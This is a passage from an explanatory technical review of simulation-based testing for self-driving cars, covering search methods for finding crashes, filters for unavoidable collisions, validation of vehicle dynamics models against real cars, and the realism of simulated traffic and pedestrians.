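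- Covering array plus simulated annealing does the same, except that it uses earlier scores to choose the continuous settings.

Simulated annealing makes a random change to the settings and keeps it if the score improves. If the score gets worse by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. With Δ = 1, it accepts the worse settings 61% of the time at T = 2, but less than 1% of the time at T = 0.2. The search can therefore escape a local optimum early on, and it rarely accepts worse settings later.

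Tuncali and colleagues ran twenty trials of each method. On average, the covering array with simulated annealing got closest to zero, the covering array with random search came second, and purely random search came last. Comparing the two covering-array methods is a fair test of guidance, because they differ only in how they choose the continuous settings. Their advantage over purely random search is harder to interpret, because after the first 47 runs both concentrate on combinations that already came close to a collision, and this might help even if those 47 runs had been random.

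The experiment also used just one street, a camera-only car, a toy controller and a detector adapted to Sim-ATAV's own virtual images. A score near zero doesn't measure how many separate faults a method finds, since twenty glancing collisions may have the same cause.

### Requirements for the detector as well as the car

The 2019 version of Sim-ATAV added lidar and radar, along with requirements for individual parts of the car. One of them limits how long a sensor may overlook an object that it could see:

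□ ( visible ∧ ¬detected → ◇[0,t] ( detected ∨ ¬visible ) )

Under one requirement, a sensor must detect a visible object within t seconds unless the object leaves its view first. Another requirement forbids a collision shortly after a period in which a sensor missed an object or put it in the wrong place. Violations of this second requirement are crashes that sensor errors may have caused.

Tuncali and colleagues tested three requirements on a new jaywalking scene with the camera as the only sensor. Their covering array had 195 runs and included every combination of values for any three of the four settings they thought mattered most, and for any two of the rest. For each requirement, they then used simulated annealing to choose 300 more runs, starting from runs that had barely passed.

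| Requirement | Violations in the 195 array runs | Further violations from annealing |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 67 | 5 |
| The camera detects visible objects in time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision soon after a camera error | 67 | 12 |

A run can violate the last requirement only if it contains a collision, so the 67 violations in the first and last rows must be the same runs. Every collision in the array therefore followed a camera error. Tuncali and colleagues warn, however, that the requirement shows only that the collision came after the error, not that the error caused it. If the car was already going too fast to stop, a perfect detector would not have prevented the collision.

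The search also worked on scenes with other vehicles. In one, the ego vehicle turned left while an oncoming car ran a red light. After 58 simulations, the program found a run in which the ego vehicle misjudged the other car's position, failed to predict the collision and braked too late. In another scene, where a collision was unlikely, the program tested a comfort requirement. After 232 simulations, it found a run in which the car released its brakes three times within 0.4 seconds, although no collision was coming.

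### Where the network's mistakes matter

Sim-ATAV simulates the whole car in every run. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) reduces the work by first finding where the network's outputs could affect the outcome.

Their example was an automatic emergency brake. Radar measured the distance to obstacles up to 30 metres away, and beyond that the car relied on a camera and an image classifier to detect them. The researchers simulated the car over a range of starting speeds and distances, first with an imaginary classifier that was always right and then with one that was always wrong. The "region of uncertainty" is the set of starting conditions that were safe with the first classifier but led to a crash with the second. They searched only this region for pictures that the real classifier got wrong, and then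 ran the complete car on those pictures.

The real classifier was AlexNet, which had to detect a stationary car on a desert road. It tended to miss the car when the image was dim and the car was in the middle of the road. The requirement was that the distance to the car never reach zero.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | AlexNet recognises the car | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | No | −24.60 |
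| 27 mph | 45 m | No | −23.86 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | No | −24.38 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | No | 7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | No | 7.67 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | No | 9.93 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Yes | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Yes | 12.41 |

For the last two rows, Dreossi and colleagues moved the stationary car sideways so that AlexNet recognised it. The speed and distance stayed the same and the crash disappeared, which is good evidence that the missed detection had caused it. Three other missed detections did not cause a crash. The table also shows that it is risky to guess a run's result from runs with similar speeds and distances. The car crashed from 25 mph and 40 metres, but stopped from 24 mph and 35 metres.

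Another network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than five metres away, but this made no difference because the brake used radar at that range. In a separate experiment, the researchers had a car brake for cows in a Udacity simulator. For braking, the car relied on a network that classified 95% of validation pictures correctly. Most of the misclassified pictures they tried led to a collision.

The method assumes that an always-wrong network is the worst case. But a network whose answer keeps changing could make the car repeatedly brake and release, and the car might then crash from a starting point that was safe with both imaginary classifiers.

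### Evolving scenarios and writing them as programs

Evolutionary algorithms are another common way to search. The program runs a group of scenarios, keeps those that came closest to failure, mixes their settings, makes a few random changes and repeats. It can optimize for several measures at once, such as a short distance to a pedestrian and a high impact speed, by keeping every scenario that no other scenario beats on all of them.

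Raja Ben Abdessalem, Shiva Nejati and colleagues applied evolutionary search to vision-based control systems in 2018. A typical use is testing whether a car brakes for pedestrians. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) describes an earlier test in which a car with emergency braking drives along an urban street and a pedestrian starts to cross. The replication uses a self-parking car in a car park, where a pillar or another vehicle hides the pedestrian. Surrogate-assisted search uses a fast model, fitted to earlier runs, to predict the results of new ones, so it needs fewer full simulations. If the model wrongly predicts that the car will pass a scenario comfortably, the search may never run that scenario and so miss the failure.

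*Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) applies search to Apollo, Baidu's complete driving system. A tester draws a pedestrian's path as a series of points, and the search shifts the points slightly. This gives the search more freedom than varying only the walking speed would, but it may produce paths that no pedestrian would take.

Someone still has to specify what may vary, and Scenic is a programming language for doing this. A tester can write that a car stands near the kerb at an angle of 10 to 20 degrees with a pedestrian behind it, and Scenic generates concrete scenes that fit the description. VerifAI, a toolkit by Dreossi, Daniel Fremont and others, can use such a program as its search space, run the scenes in a simulator and use their robustness values to choose new ones. Scenic is appealing because other people can read the program and see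 exactly which scenes the search could have produced. One research team also used Scenic to select scenarios for tests with a real car.

### Looking for the most likely crash

The searches so far treat a strange crash and an ordinary one alike. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure. In the notation of *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), it tries to

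maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here, s is the state of the scene at each step, a is what the test program makes the surroundings do, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. Researchers first used the method on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted it to a car approaching a crosswalk.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes how the search works for that crosswalk. At each step, the program chooses the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of their positions and speeds. It learns by trial and error to increase its reward. Unusual choices reduce the reward more than ordinary ones, and a run that ends without a failure loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car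 and the pedestrian. The program therefore gets the highest reward by causing a failure with choices that are as ordinary as possible.

This experiment used no camera images or neural network. The car followed a standard formula for keeping its distance, and random measurement errors took the place of a detector. How likely a failure is judged to be therefore depends on the model of those errors. For example, if the model gives each frame an independent 10% chance of a missed pedestrian, forty misses in a row have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and the search will avoid them. If the model leaves out persistent mistakes, such as a detector's repeated failure to recognize sitting children, adaptive stress testing will avoid one of the most important kinds of failure.

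### Crashes that nobody could avoid

A program that controls the pedestrians and searches for collisions can cause one simply by walking them into the car. Corso and colleagues saw this in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. The original method returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian had moved too close to a car that had stopped well before the crosswalk. Similarly, *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a most likely failure in which the pedestrian enters the street and hits the car just as it passes. These are valid results of the search, but they are almost no use for judging how well the car drives.

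Corso and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which rewards the search for finding failures whose paths differ from those it has already found. With this reward, the 25 failures included four in which the front car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the rear car followed too closely. The pedestrian still caused the other 15.

Their second remedy uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that assigns blame. If the obstacle ahead is stationary and the car reacts instantly, the minimum safe distance is

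d = v² / (2b)

where v is the car's speed and b is the braking that the rules demand. At 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) and the study's value of about 6.9 m/s², d is 9 metres. Once the situation is dangerous, the car must brake at least that hard, and if it does not, the rules count its behaviour as improper. The search earned its full reward only for collisions in which the car had behaved improperly for a large enough share of the run. In most of the collisions it now found, that share was above 25%. In one, measurement errors kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it, which is much more useful to an engineer than a pedestrian running into its side.

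However, the blame depends on the numbers used in the rules. Corso and colleagues set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car had no delay. With a reaction time of half a second, the full formula gives a safe distance of about 15 metres instead of 9, so the same run can count as dangerous earlier.

Testers can also exclude unavoidable collisions before running a test. In *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019) assumed that a car travelling at 9 m/s needs 12 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.33 seconds at that speed. They counted a test as useful only if a pedestrian entered the car's path between 1.33 and 2.33 seconds ahead of it. With three pedestrians moving at random, 42.7% of tests were useful. When the pedestrians walked along the pavement and crossed as the car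 came near, the share rose to 85.5%. The car never braked or steered, so these percentages measure the quality of the tests, not of any driving system.

A serious weakness of a stopping-distance filter is that it accepts the car's actual speed as given. A careful driver slows down beside parked cars because a child might run out. A driving system that does not slow down has a longer stopping distance, so the filter excludes more of its collisions as unavoidable. Testers who use such a filter should therefore calculate stopping distance from the speed a careful driver would choose, not the car's actual speed.

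Unavoidable crashes may also have inflated the count of 67 collisions in the 2019 Sim-ATAV experiment. The car's starting speed ranged from 10 to 30 m/s, and when the pedestrian was directly in front, the car was 1.4 seconds away. If it started to brake only then, at 8 m/s², it could stop in time only if it was going no faster than about 22 m/s. The pedestrian's "walking speed" went up to 6 m/s, which is a sprint. Tuncali and colleagues designed the scene to require hard braking, and they acknowledge that a plain no-collision rule is too strict when the test program controls the other road users. They suggest applying the rule only to stationary objects, or adding assumptions about when the car should be able to avoid a crash.

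A tester could apply the perfect classifier from compositional falsification by repeating each of the 67 runs with the pedestrian's true position in place of the detector's output. If the car stops, the detector was at fault. If it still hits the pedestrian, the tester can repeat the run at a lower speed to see whether more cautious driving would have prevented the crash. This takes only a few extra runs per collision and seems more informative than a blame rule, though it does not show whether the scenario is plausible.

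### Current driving networks, and scenarios from language models

Most of these experiments used small detectors or hand-written controllers from before 2021, so their failure counts are weak evidence about current systems. The search methods are easier to reuse because simulated annealing and evolutionary search need only the settings and score of each run. A tester can apply them to a large end-to-end network without examining its internals.

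Some of the requirements are harder to reuse with an end-to-end network that never outputs a list of detected objects. A tester can still check for collisions and harsh braking from the car's movements alone, but can't check whether the network detected a pedestrian within one second or rerun a crash with a perfect detector.

Newer frameworks still look for rare and difficult situations, which *CORTEX-AVD* (2025) calls corner cases. Another approach, multi-fidelity testing, combines simulators of different accuracy (*SimFusion*, 2026). For example, a tester might try many scenarios in a fast, rough simulator and repeat only the promising ones in a slow, detailed one. But a failure caused by glare or a skidding tyre may not appear in the rough simulator, so the tester would never run that scenario in the detailed one.

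Tuncali and colleagues left the choice of scene to designers and their intuition about what is difficult. A language model can also propose scenes, in ordinary words or as code for a simulator, and might well suggest one the designers had not considered, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. However, the tester then has to check that the code matches the description, since a pedestrian who should be hidden behind the lorry may appear in plain view. However convincing the description, the tester also has to check, as with any other crash, whether the car could have avoided it and whether the scene could really happen.

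### When the search finds nothing

A car can pass all 200 simulations in a search even if the search space contains failing scenarios. If those scenarios make up one thousandth of the space, 200 independent random runs have an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of missing them all. A guided search may do better, but its runs are not independent, so this calculation does not apply, and there is no equally simple way to estimate what it may have missed.

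Guided search helps only if the scores get worse as the search approaches a failure, which is not always the case with neural networks. When Dreossi and colleagues tested Inception-v3 on evenly spread pictures, they found an error surrounded by correct answers. If a crash depends on an error like that, the neighbouring runs may all avoid a crash by a wide margin, so their scores would not guide simulated annealing towards it.

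A better algorithm can't remove this limit entirely because, as Tuncali and colleagues point out, no algorithm can decide in general whether every possible run of such a system meets its requirement. Dreossi and colleagues hope for proofs in restricted cases. If a program could prove the car safe outside the region of uncertainty, and testers could then cover that region systematically, they would have a guarantee for that model of the car, but it would not cover hazards that the virtual scene leaves out.

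Developers can at least check whether their search can find the kind of fault they worry about by putting a known one back into the software, such as an old detector that missed white cars in fog, and running the same 200 simulations. If the search misses that fault, its failure to find a new one is little evidence that the software has none.

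## Checking simulated vehicles, pedestrians and traffic against measurements

Whether a simulated scenario ends in a crash depends on how the virtual car brakes and how the virtual pedestrian walks. Engineers can check the virtual car by driving a real one and comparing its measurements with the simulation. Checking the virtual pedestrian is much harder, particularly in the last second before an impact.

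### An emergency stop from 50 km/h

A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops within

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed in metres per second, g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient, the largest horizontal force that the tyres can get from the road divided by the weight on them. Dry asphalt has a μ of roughly 0.8. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car needs 12.3 metres if μ is 0.8 and 14.1 metres if μ is 0.7.

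Suppose a pedestrian is standing 13 metres ahead. The table also shows the effect of a 0.2-second brake delay, during which the car travels another 2.8 metres before it starts to slow.

| Friction | Brake delay | Stopping distance | Result for a pedestrian 13 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | 12.3 m | Car stops 0.7 m short |
| 0.7 | None | 14.1 m | Impact at about 14 km/h |
| 0.8 | 0.2 s | 15.1 m | Impact at about 21 km/h |
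| 0.7 | 0.2 s | 16.8 m | Impact at about 26 km/h |

The driving software is identical in all four rows. If the simulated car behaves like the first row and the real car behaves like any of the others, the test gives false confidence.

In this example, leaving out the delay causes a larger error than getting the friction wrong. The distance added by a delay grows in proportion to speed, but the distance added by low friction grows with the square of speed, so above about 80 km/h the friction error is larger. *VehDyn* (2026) reports that slippery roads also lengthen emergency stops, more so at higher speeds, in simulations that combine CARLA with CarSim, a commercial vehicle dynamics program. The type of vehicle made little difference, which agrees with the formula because the car's mass cancels out. This agreement is between two calculations and involves no measured stops.

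An error of 0.1 in the friction coefficient is also fairly common. *Demonstrating HOUND* (2023) checked the BeamNG simulator by driving a small off-road car on flat outdoor tiles, and could only estimate the coefficient as 0.65, give or take 0.1. A car braking from 50 km/h would stop in 13.1 metres at the high end of that range and 17.9 metres at the low end.

### From two wheels to a whole car

The stopping formula treats the car as a sliding block. To simulate steering, engineers can choose from a ladder of vehicle dynamics models.

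The kinematic bicycle model is near the bottom. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, write it as

dX/dt = V · cos(ψ + β)

dY/dt = V · sin(ψ + β)

dψ/dt = (V / Lr) · sin β

β = arctan( tan δ · Lr / (Lf + Lr) )

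X and Y give the car's position, V is its speed and ψ is its heading. The steering angle of the front wheel is δ, and Lf and Lr are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. β is the angle between the car's heading and the direction its centre of gravity moves. Two more lines change the speed and steering angle according to the driving software's commands.

For a car with axles 1.35 metres in front of and behind its centre of gravity, a steering angle of 5 degrees at 50 km/h gives a turning radius of 31 metres and a lateral acceleration of 6.2 m/s². The equations don't include friction, so the virtual car would make the same turn on ice.

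Polack and colleagues therefore recommend the model only while the lateral acceleration stays below 0.5μg, half of what the road's friction can supply. They derived the limit by comparing the bicycle with a more detailed simulated car on constant curves, so it is not a direct measurement either. Since lateral acceleration is V²/R for a curve of radius R, the limit becomes a maximum speed for each curve:

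| Radius of curve | Maximum speed, friction 0.8 | Maximum speed, friction 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 23 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 30 m | 39 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 100 m | 71 km/h | 50 km/h |

Most city driving stays within these speeds, but an emergency swerve may not. At 50 km/h, the car needs a lateral acceleration of about 9 m/s² to move two metres sideways within the 13 metres before the pedestrian. Tyres on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 supply at most 7.8 m/s². A kinematic bicycle model can still make the swerve if its steering turns fast enough, so the tester would record a pass for a manoeuvre that no ordinary car could complete on that road.

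The dynamic bicycle model adds tyres that slip. A rolling tyre produces a sideways force only when it points in a slightly different direction from the one in which it moves, and the angle between the two directions is the slip angle. Brunner, Ghignone and colleagues (2025), in *R-CARLA*, use equations that amount to

m · (dv/dt + u · r) = Ff · cos δ + Fr

I · dr/dt = Lf · Ff · cos δ − Lr · Fr

Here u is the forward speed, v the sideways speed and r the rate at which the car turns. The front and rear tyres produce the sideways forces Ff and Fr, m is the car's mass and I is its resistance to being turned. The first equation gives how quickly the car moves sideways, and the second how quickly it rotates.

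The result then depends on how the model relates tyre force to slip angle. In a linear tyre model, doubling the angle always doubles the force. Real tyres behave this way only at small angles. At larger angles, the force levels off and then falls. Polack and colleagues cite an acceleration limit of about 0.5g, or 4.9 m/s², for the linear model on a normal road. Simulators that must go beyond this limit usually use Hans Pacejka's "magic formula", a curve fitted to tyre measurements that includes the peak in force and the decline after it.

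The more detailed dynamic bicycle model isn't better at every speed. It calculates slip angles by dividing sideways speed by forward speed, so its equations become unreliable as the car comes to a halt, including at the end of an emergency stop. Polack and colleagues also cite a comparison of two controllers, one planning with each bicycle model, in which the controller using the kinematic model worked better in most cases except at high speed.

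A bicycle model doesn't separate the left and right wheels and, in the versions above, has no suspension. Multi-body models represent each wheel separately and let the car's body pitch and roll on its springs. During hard braking, the body pitches forward and load moves to the front tyres. With a centre of gravity 0.55 metres above the road, a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a μ of 0.8, the front axle gains about 16% of the car's weight, so an even split becomes 66 to 34. The rear tyres can then provide much less braking force and lose sideways grip sooner. A simulator must model this load transfer to predict whether a car that brakes and swerves at the same time will spin.

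Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to simulating a vehicle in detail. A multi-body model with 35 state variables in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2026) takes about 0.1 milliseconds on a laptop processor to compute each 0.8-millisecond step of driving. It is harder to find the right values for the tyres, springs and dampers, and manufacturers often keep these private.

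### Comparing a model with a real car

To validate a dynamics model, engineers put a real car through a standard manoeuvre, repeat it in simulation and check whether the measured and simulated curves agree within a tolerance.

Steady cornering is the gentlest manoeuvre. Under standard 19364 (ISO, 2016), the tester drives round a circle, normally with a radius of 100 metres, at increasing speeds, or holds the speed constant and slowly turns the steering wheel. The tester records lateral acceleration, steering-wheel angle, roll angle and sideslip (the β of the bicycle model). The simulated results define a band on a graph, and the measurements from at least three physical runs should fall inside it. Testers may set the simulated road's friction to that of the test surface, but may not adjust the model's other inputs to get a better match.

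Another ISO standard, 19365 (2016), covers a severe manoeuvre called "sine with dwell". A robot turns the steering wheel one way, then the other, holds it there for half a second and straightens it. The robot repeats this with increasingly large angles to test whether the electronic stability control keeps the car from spinning. According to the standard, a simulator that can't reproduce steady cornering should not go on to this test.

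ISO (2021) added standard 22140 for sudden steering. In its step-steer test, a driver or robot quickly turns the wheel to a fixed angle and holds it there. ISO's 2020 draft calls for comparing simulation and measurement on how long the car takes to respond, how strongly it turns for a given steering angle and how far it overshoots before settling. It sets tolerances as percentage errors, but the parties involved can agree on different ones.

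These three standards cover steering, so a model that meets all of them may still brake incorrectly. *Model Validation of the 2006 BMW 330i* (2007) describes a broader check for a driving simulator, with braking, steady turns, sudden turns and severe lane changes. The engineers first switched off the real car's stability control, because its corrections can hide errors in the model's springs and tyres. They later switched it on for the sudden turn and the lane change.

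A simulation within a percentage tolerance can also give the wrong test result. For example, if a real car stops in 12.9, 13.2 and 13.5 metres on three attempts and the simulated car stops in 12.3, the simulated distance is 7% below the average, within a 10% tolerance. But with a pedestrian 13 metres ahead, the simulated car stops in time, while the real car hits the pedestrian in two of the three attempts. For a pass or fail test, the tolerance has to be smaller than the distance left between the stopped simulated car and the pedestrian, here 0.7 metres.

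ISO warns that each of its comparisons covers only a small part of a car's behaviour. Claims that a simulator has a "validated" vehicle model seem best read the same way, so it is useful to ask which manoeuvre and surface the validation covered, and how close the car was to the limit of grip.

The measured error also depends on the reference. *TerrainForge* (2026), which presents a tool for editing the shape of virtual roads, compared its vehicle model with the simulator CarSim and found speed errors below 0.01 m/s on hills not used for fitting. Errors were larger against recordings from real roads. Assuming a flat road gave a typical error of 1.03 degrees in the car's pitch. Including the road's real slope cut this to 0.24 degrees, and adding a suspension model brought no measurable improvement in this test, with an error of 0.26 degrees.

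Racing engineers also calibrate simple models against detailed ones. *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes using simulated manoeuvres that would be unsafe on a track as reference data for single-track (bicycle) models. This is sensible when the real car is not available, but any error in the detailed model carries over to the simple one.

### What simplification does to a controller

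The bands above compare cars given the same steering. In closed loop, the driving software corrects some of the car model's errors and may amplify others, so a model can look poor in isolation and still give the right result, or the reverse.

Sagmeister and colleagues measured this with an autonomous race car that reached 267 km/h at Monza in June 2023. They had the real car's controller drive their multi-body model along the same target path. They then altered the model in seven ways and repeated the lap 30 times with each version, because even identical runs differed slightly. They measured the car's largest sideways distance from its target path.

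The full model came within about 0.1 metres of the real lap on average. Versions with no actuator delay or with 10% less aerodynamic downforce did about as well. The version without load transfer was off by about 0.2 metres. The single-track version, the version with 10% less grip and the versions with simpler tyres were off by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, more than 40% of the true value.

In every version except the one with reduced grip, the virtual car tended to stay closer to its path than the real car had, an error that can give testers false confidence.

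In further runs, the researchers scaled the lap's speed up and down. They had no real laps at these speeds, so they could only compare the altered models with the full one. Most simplifications mattered less at lower lateral accelerations and much more near the limit, where a 10% change in grip had more than 18 times the effect of any simplification. However, the effect of ignoring actuator delay did not shrink in gentle driving, so a simulator for city traffic needs to include that delay even if it can do without a detailed suspension.

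The comparison is probably a bit unfair to the simple models. Sagmeister and colleagues fitted the full model's tyre and suspension values to recorded driving, then derived the simpler versions from it without refitting them. A single-track model fitted separately might have done better. They also had just one real lap, a very stiff car and a controller designed to tolerate modelling errors. Their main advice, to get the tyre values right before adding more mechanics, still looks sound for ordinary cars.

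### How good are CARLA's and BeamNG's cars?

Brunner and colleagues had a half-scale autonomous go-kart drive a lap and rebuilt the track in CARLA. With CARLA's own vehicle physics, the simulated lap time differed from the real one by 5.48 seconds. With their dynamic bicycle model and a Pacejka tyre model, the error fell to 1.03 seconds, and the error in the largest sideways deviation fell from 1.12 to 0.73 metres.

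A bicycle model therefore beat a four-wheel physics engine, which fits the view that correct parameter values matter more than the number of parts in the model. But CARLA's physics is meant for urban cars and a go-kart is a hard test for it, so the 5.48 seconds can't be carried over to a family car.

The experiment also shows that errors can offset one another, so comparing only a single figure such as lap time can miss them. When Brunner and colleagues gave the controller the kart's exact position instead of an estimate from simulated sensors, the lap-time error fell again, to 0.46 seconds. But the error in the average sideways deviation rose from 0.18 to 0.54 metres, which was worse than with CARLA's physics.

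By default, CARLA turns the wheels less for the same steering command as the car goes faster. *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), a system that keeps vehicles inside a permitted area, replaced this speed-dependent steering curve with a constant so that CARLA's cars would match a bicycle model. An end-to-end network that outputs steering commands would drive differently under the two settings. *DynLimit* (2026), a benchmark for driving near the limit of grip, treats the declared vehicle, actuator and simulation settings as part of the measurement, and other studies would benefit from doing the same.

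According to *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), BeamNG builds vehicles from parts that bend and crumple, while CARLA's vehicles stay rigid in a crash. Deformable parts help testers judge how severe an impact was. They matter less for testing whether the car stops before reaching a pedestrian, because that depends on the brakes, tyres and road.

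Vehicle-in-the-loop tests use a real car instead of a vehicle model. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) describes a test in which a car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers, and its measured motion updates its position in CARLA. The test therefore includes the real delay of the car's actuators. But rollers don't reproduce a wet street, so the friction in the braking example remains an assumption.

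Few researchers check how improving the vehicle model affects the final test result. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 report measures from more than one of four categories: sensors and perception, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

### Replayed traffic and traffic that follows rules

A simulation needs realistic traffic as well as an accurate model of the ego vehicle. The easiest way to get realistic traffic is to replay a recording, in which every agent vehicle and pedestrian moves exactly as a real one did. But the replayed agents don't react when the ego vehicle does something the recorded driver did not. If the ego vehicle brakes a second earlier, the recorded car behind runs into it, which is a false alarm because a real driver would probably have slowed down. A replay can also hide a danger. A pedestrian who stopped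 at the kerb because the recorded driver was going fast will stop there again, even if the ego vehicle approaches slowly enough that a real person might cross.

Rule-based agents do react. A common choice for vehicles is the intelligent driver model (IDM), which calculates a driver's acceleration as

a = A · [ 1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)² ]

s* = s₀ + v · T + v · Δv / (2√(A · B))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its driver's desired speed and s the gap to the vehicle ahead. A is the driver's maximum acceleration, and B is a comfortable braking rate. The desired gap s* is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance travelled in a time gap T and a term that grows when the vehicle is closing in at a relative speed Δv. At a steady 50 km/h, with a minimum distance of 2 metres and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the desired gap is about 23 metres. If the actual gap is smaller, the vehicle slows down.

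IDM drivers are never distracted. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there, the IDM car behind starts to react at the next time step. A distracted person who reacts 1.5 seconds late travels another 21 metres before reacting. A system that often brakes for no reason may therefore pass every test if all the traffic behind it uses IDM.

Many simulators use a social force model for pedestrians. Each person accelerates towards a preferred walking speed and direction, while other people, walls and vehicles push them away with an imaginary force that weakens with distance. This works reasonably well for crowds in a station, but near a car the simulated pedestrians drift smoothly out of the way, whereas a real person may stop suddenly or run.

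SUMO, an open-source program for simulating the traffic of whole cities, uses rules of this sort for its vehicles and simplifies how they move. Testers increasingly run traffic and vehicle dynamics simulations together, and a disagreement between the two could bias the results. Widner et al. (2026) therefore compared SUMO's vehicles with a vehicle dynamics simulation in roundabouts, right turns, overtaking and U-turns.

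Developers can also base simulated agents on how people drive in a simulator. In *Mind the Gap*, 25 participants drove in CARLA through scenes rebuilt from drone recordings of German motorways. When another car cut in, they braked similarly to the recorded drivers, but how well other behaviour matched depended on the scenario. Developers who use such data should therefore check each manoeuvre separately.

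### Learned road users and their scores

Learned agents are neural networks trained to imitate recorded road users. Some, such as SMART, divide movement into short pieces and predict the next piece from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Other agents learn by self-play, driving among copies of themselves and improving by trial and error.

Researchers usually compare simulated road users on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, run by the robotaxi company Waymo. According to *ECoSim* (2026), an entry must simulate 32 different 8-second futures for every scene, with up to 128 road users in each. The score measures how probable the recorded behaviour is among the simulated futures. For example, if a real pedestrian walked at 1.4 m/s and the simulated pedestrian walked at about that speed in 16 of the 32 futures, the recorded speed gets a likelihood of about 0.5.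 If none of the futures matched that speed, the likelihood is near zero.

The challenge does this for several features and takes a weighted average, which ranges from 0 to 1. Kinematic features are speeds and accelerations. Interactive features include collisions, the distance to the nearest object and the time to collision, while map-based features include leaving the road. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that collisions are weighted more heavily than distances because they are critical to safety.

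*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists these results under the 2025 rules:

| Agents | Kinematic | Interactive | Map-based | Overall realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| VBD | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

"Constant velocity" means that every agent keeps moving in a straight line at its current speed, even through walls and other agents. This scores 0.40, so a score of 0.79 does not mean that the agents are 79% realistic. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because people behave differently in the same situation and no single recorded movement was certain to happen.

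Rule-based traffic does fairly well by this measure. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO under the 2024 scoring rules. Waymo changes the features and weights every year, so this score isn't comparable with those in the table above, but simple rules clearly capture a good deal of everyday driving.

A higher overall score doesn't necessarily mean safer or more plausible encounters. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a small version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving had the best overall score, 0.755. Agents trained mostly by self-play, with some human data to keep them from driving strangely, scored 0.725 but collided less often. These agents may be better for crash testing, because if simulated road users keep hitting one another, the tester can't tell which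 of the ego vehicle's collisions are its own fault. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists a separate measure for this, the rate of collisions among simulated road users, excluding the ego vehicle.

Testers can also measure how much their results depend on the choice of simulated traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) ran the same driving programs among IDM vehicles, SMART agents, self-play agents and "expert" traffic. The researchers could also ask agents to be aggressive or cautious. The aggressive agents generally drove faster and overtook more, but in some scenes agents did not behave as requested, so testers who want a reckless driver have to check that the agent actually drove recklessly. If a driving system passes among one kind of traffic and fails among another, testers should find out which kind is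 closer to local traffic before trusting either result.

### The last second before an impact

Pedestrians are hardest to simulate in the situations where the result matters most. The car that brakes from 50 km/h with a μ of 0.7 and no delay reaches a pedestrian 13 metres ahead after about 1.5 seconds. If the pedestrian has just stepped into the car's path and keeps walking at 1.4 m/s, they cover about two metres in that time and just get clear of a car 1.8 metres wide. If they freeze for half a second, the car hits them at 14 km/h. Half a second of hesitation can therefore change the test result, as can a change in μ from 0.7 to 0.8.

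A car's motion over the next second depends largely on its speed and tyre grip, but a pedestrian can stop, turn round or jump back within a step or two. Their reaction depends on whether they have seen the car and what they expect it to do. Recordings show where people walked, but seldom what they noticed. The recordings also contain very few near-collisions, so a pedestrian model trained on this data has few examples of how people react to them.

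An agent model could get an excellent realism score even if its pedestrians behave absurdly in front of a braking car. At ten steps per second, the last half second before an impact makes up only 5 of the 80 steps in a Waymo scene, and the score averages those steps with ordinary walking and with many uneventful scenes. Time to collision, the measure most closely related to danger, now covers only vehicles (*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2025).

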